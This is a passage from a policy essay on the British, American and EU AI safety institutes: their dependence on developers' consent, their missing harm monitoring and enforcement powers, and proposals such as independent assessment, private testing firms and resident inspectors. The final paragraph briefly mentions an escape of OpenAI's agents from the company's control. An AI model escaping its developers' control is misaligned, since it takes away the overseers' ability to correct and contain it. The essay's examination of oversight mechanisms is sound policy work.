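The institutes' reliance on developers' consent explains more of what they left out. A tester that needs a company's permission to see an unreleased model has reason not to threaten that company with fines or a low public ranking. But the 2021 plan needed only an ordinary customer account, which a government can get without negotiating. The need for consent therefore explains the lack of audits better than the lack of monitoring.

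National security has shaped the institutes' current work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the American agreements as focused on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift from AI safety to AI security between Biden's order and Trump's. But this shift came too late to explain what the institutes originally left out. In 2023, Britain's institute listed bias and other effects on society among its subjects, but it was not given the task of recording harms.

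Britain's deference to existing regulators is a better explanation for why the institute did not do this work. The government relies on them to apply its AI principles, as Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* explains, so it could regard a chatbot's medical mistakes as a matter for the medicines regulator. But deference does not explain why central monitoring stayed so limited, since the 2023 white paper had also promised a central team to spot risks that individual regulators would miss.

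The remaining, simpler explanation for the gap in monitoring is that ministers cared more about the next model. A government could have started a record of harms without a new law, a developer's permission or many scarce specialists. Neither government gave a public reason for leaving monitoring out, so this is an inference from what they did.

### Did the lack of enforcement help?

The British, American and Japanese institutes began without regulatory powers, according to Whittaker's summary of a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. There is a good case that this made them possible, because they could open without waiting for a law and, like ARC, could not punish a developer for what they found. Other governments could easily copy the design. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries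 and credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

Six months after Britain's AI Safety Institute opened, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that testing meant little without powers to compel access and block unsafe products. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the British testers the early access they had requested. The access testers did get was usually through an API, with no view of the training data. A company could also show them one version of a model and release another. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected effective regulation to cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps funded by a levy on the industry.

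They went too far in calling testing without such powers meaningless. A developer that learns of a security flaw usually wants to fix it, even without an order. Access also improved later in 2024. Their argument is much stronger when the fix would mean cancelling a profitable launch, because the developer's interests then conflict with the tester's. The White House's temporary block on British testing in 2026 showed that testers can also depend on a foreign government's permission.

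Voluntary testing may also work partly because companies fear compulsion. When Trump signed his order in June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expected the leading developers to take part, if only to head off stricter rules later. If that is right, a government that permanently rules out compulsion loses some of its influence over voluntary tests. The American government has not really ruled it out in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Britain has no comparable power over a company in San Francisco.

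The EU's experience shows that a government needs technical staff as well as legal powers. The Commission can demand almost anything, but its evaluation unit has only 36 people. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, though it cannot compel anyone to provide a model. If Britain had waited for a law in 2023, it might now have that power but too few people to do the testing.

### Proposals to revive the omitted ideas

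Several American proposals would restore parts of what the institutes left out. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a House bill, would require evaluation of certain systems before their developers deploy them. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that covers transparency and security testing for frontier models.

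The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) would keep Trump's voluntary scheme but have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently. At present the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The proposal, written by Mingyan Liu, would also have NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner with early access.

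These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings. They depend on the government agencies that sponsor them rather than on money from AI developers, so they would be better placed to catch a technical mistake than to resist political pressure. Liu's plan would give officials better evidence, but the benchmarks would stay classified, so it would not restore the public reports that the American centre stopped issuing.

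In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and to support a market of private testing firms, partly by setting requirements for those that examine AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify firms that met the requirements. The UK government had already adopted the aim of a larger market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The institute has little time to test ordinary products, such as the symptom chatbot, so more testers would help there. But a certified firm would have no more right to access an unreleased model than the institute has.

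*The Closing Window* goes furthest. Besides compulsory reporting, it suggests outside audits, interviews with developers' staff, and inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at American power stations. A resident inspector might have noticed the escape of OpenAI's agents before the company announced it. But inspectors also have to know which findings are serious enough to act on, and the paper concedes that translating benchmark results into a level of risk is hard and that setting clear red lines is even harder.
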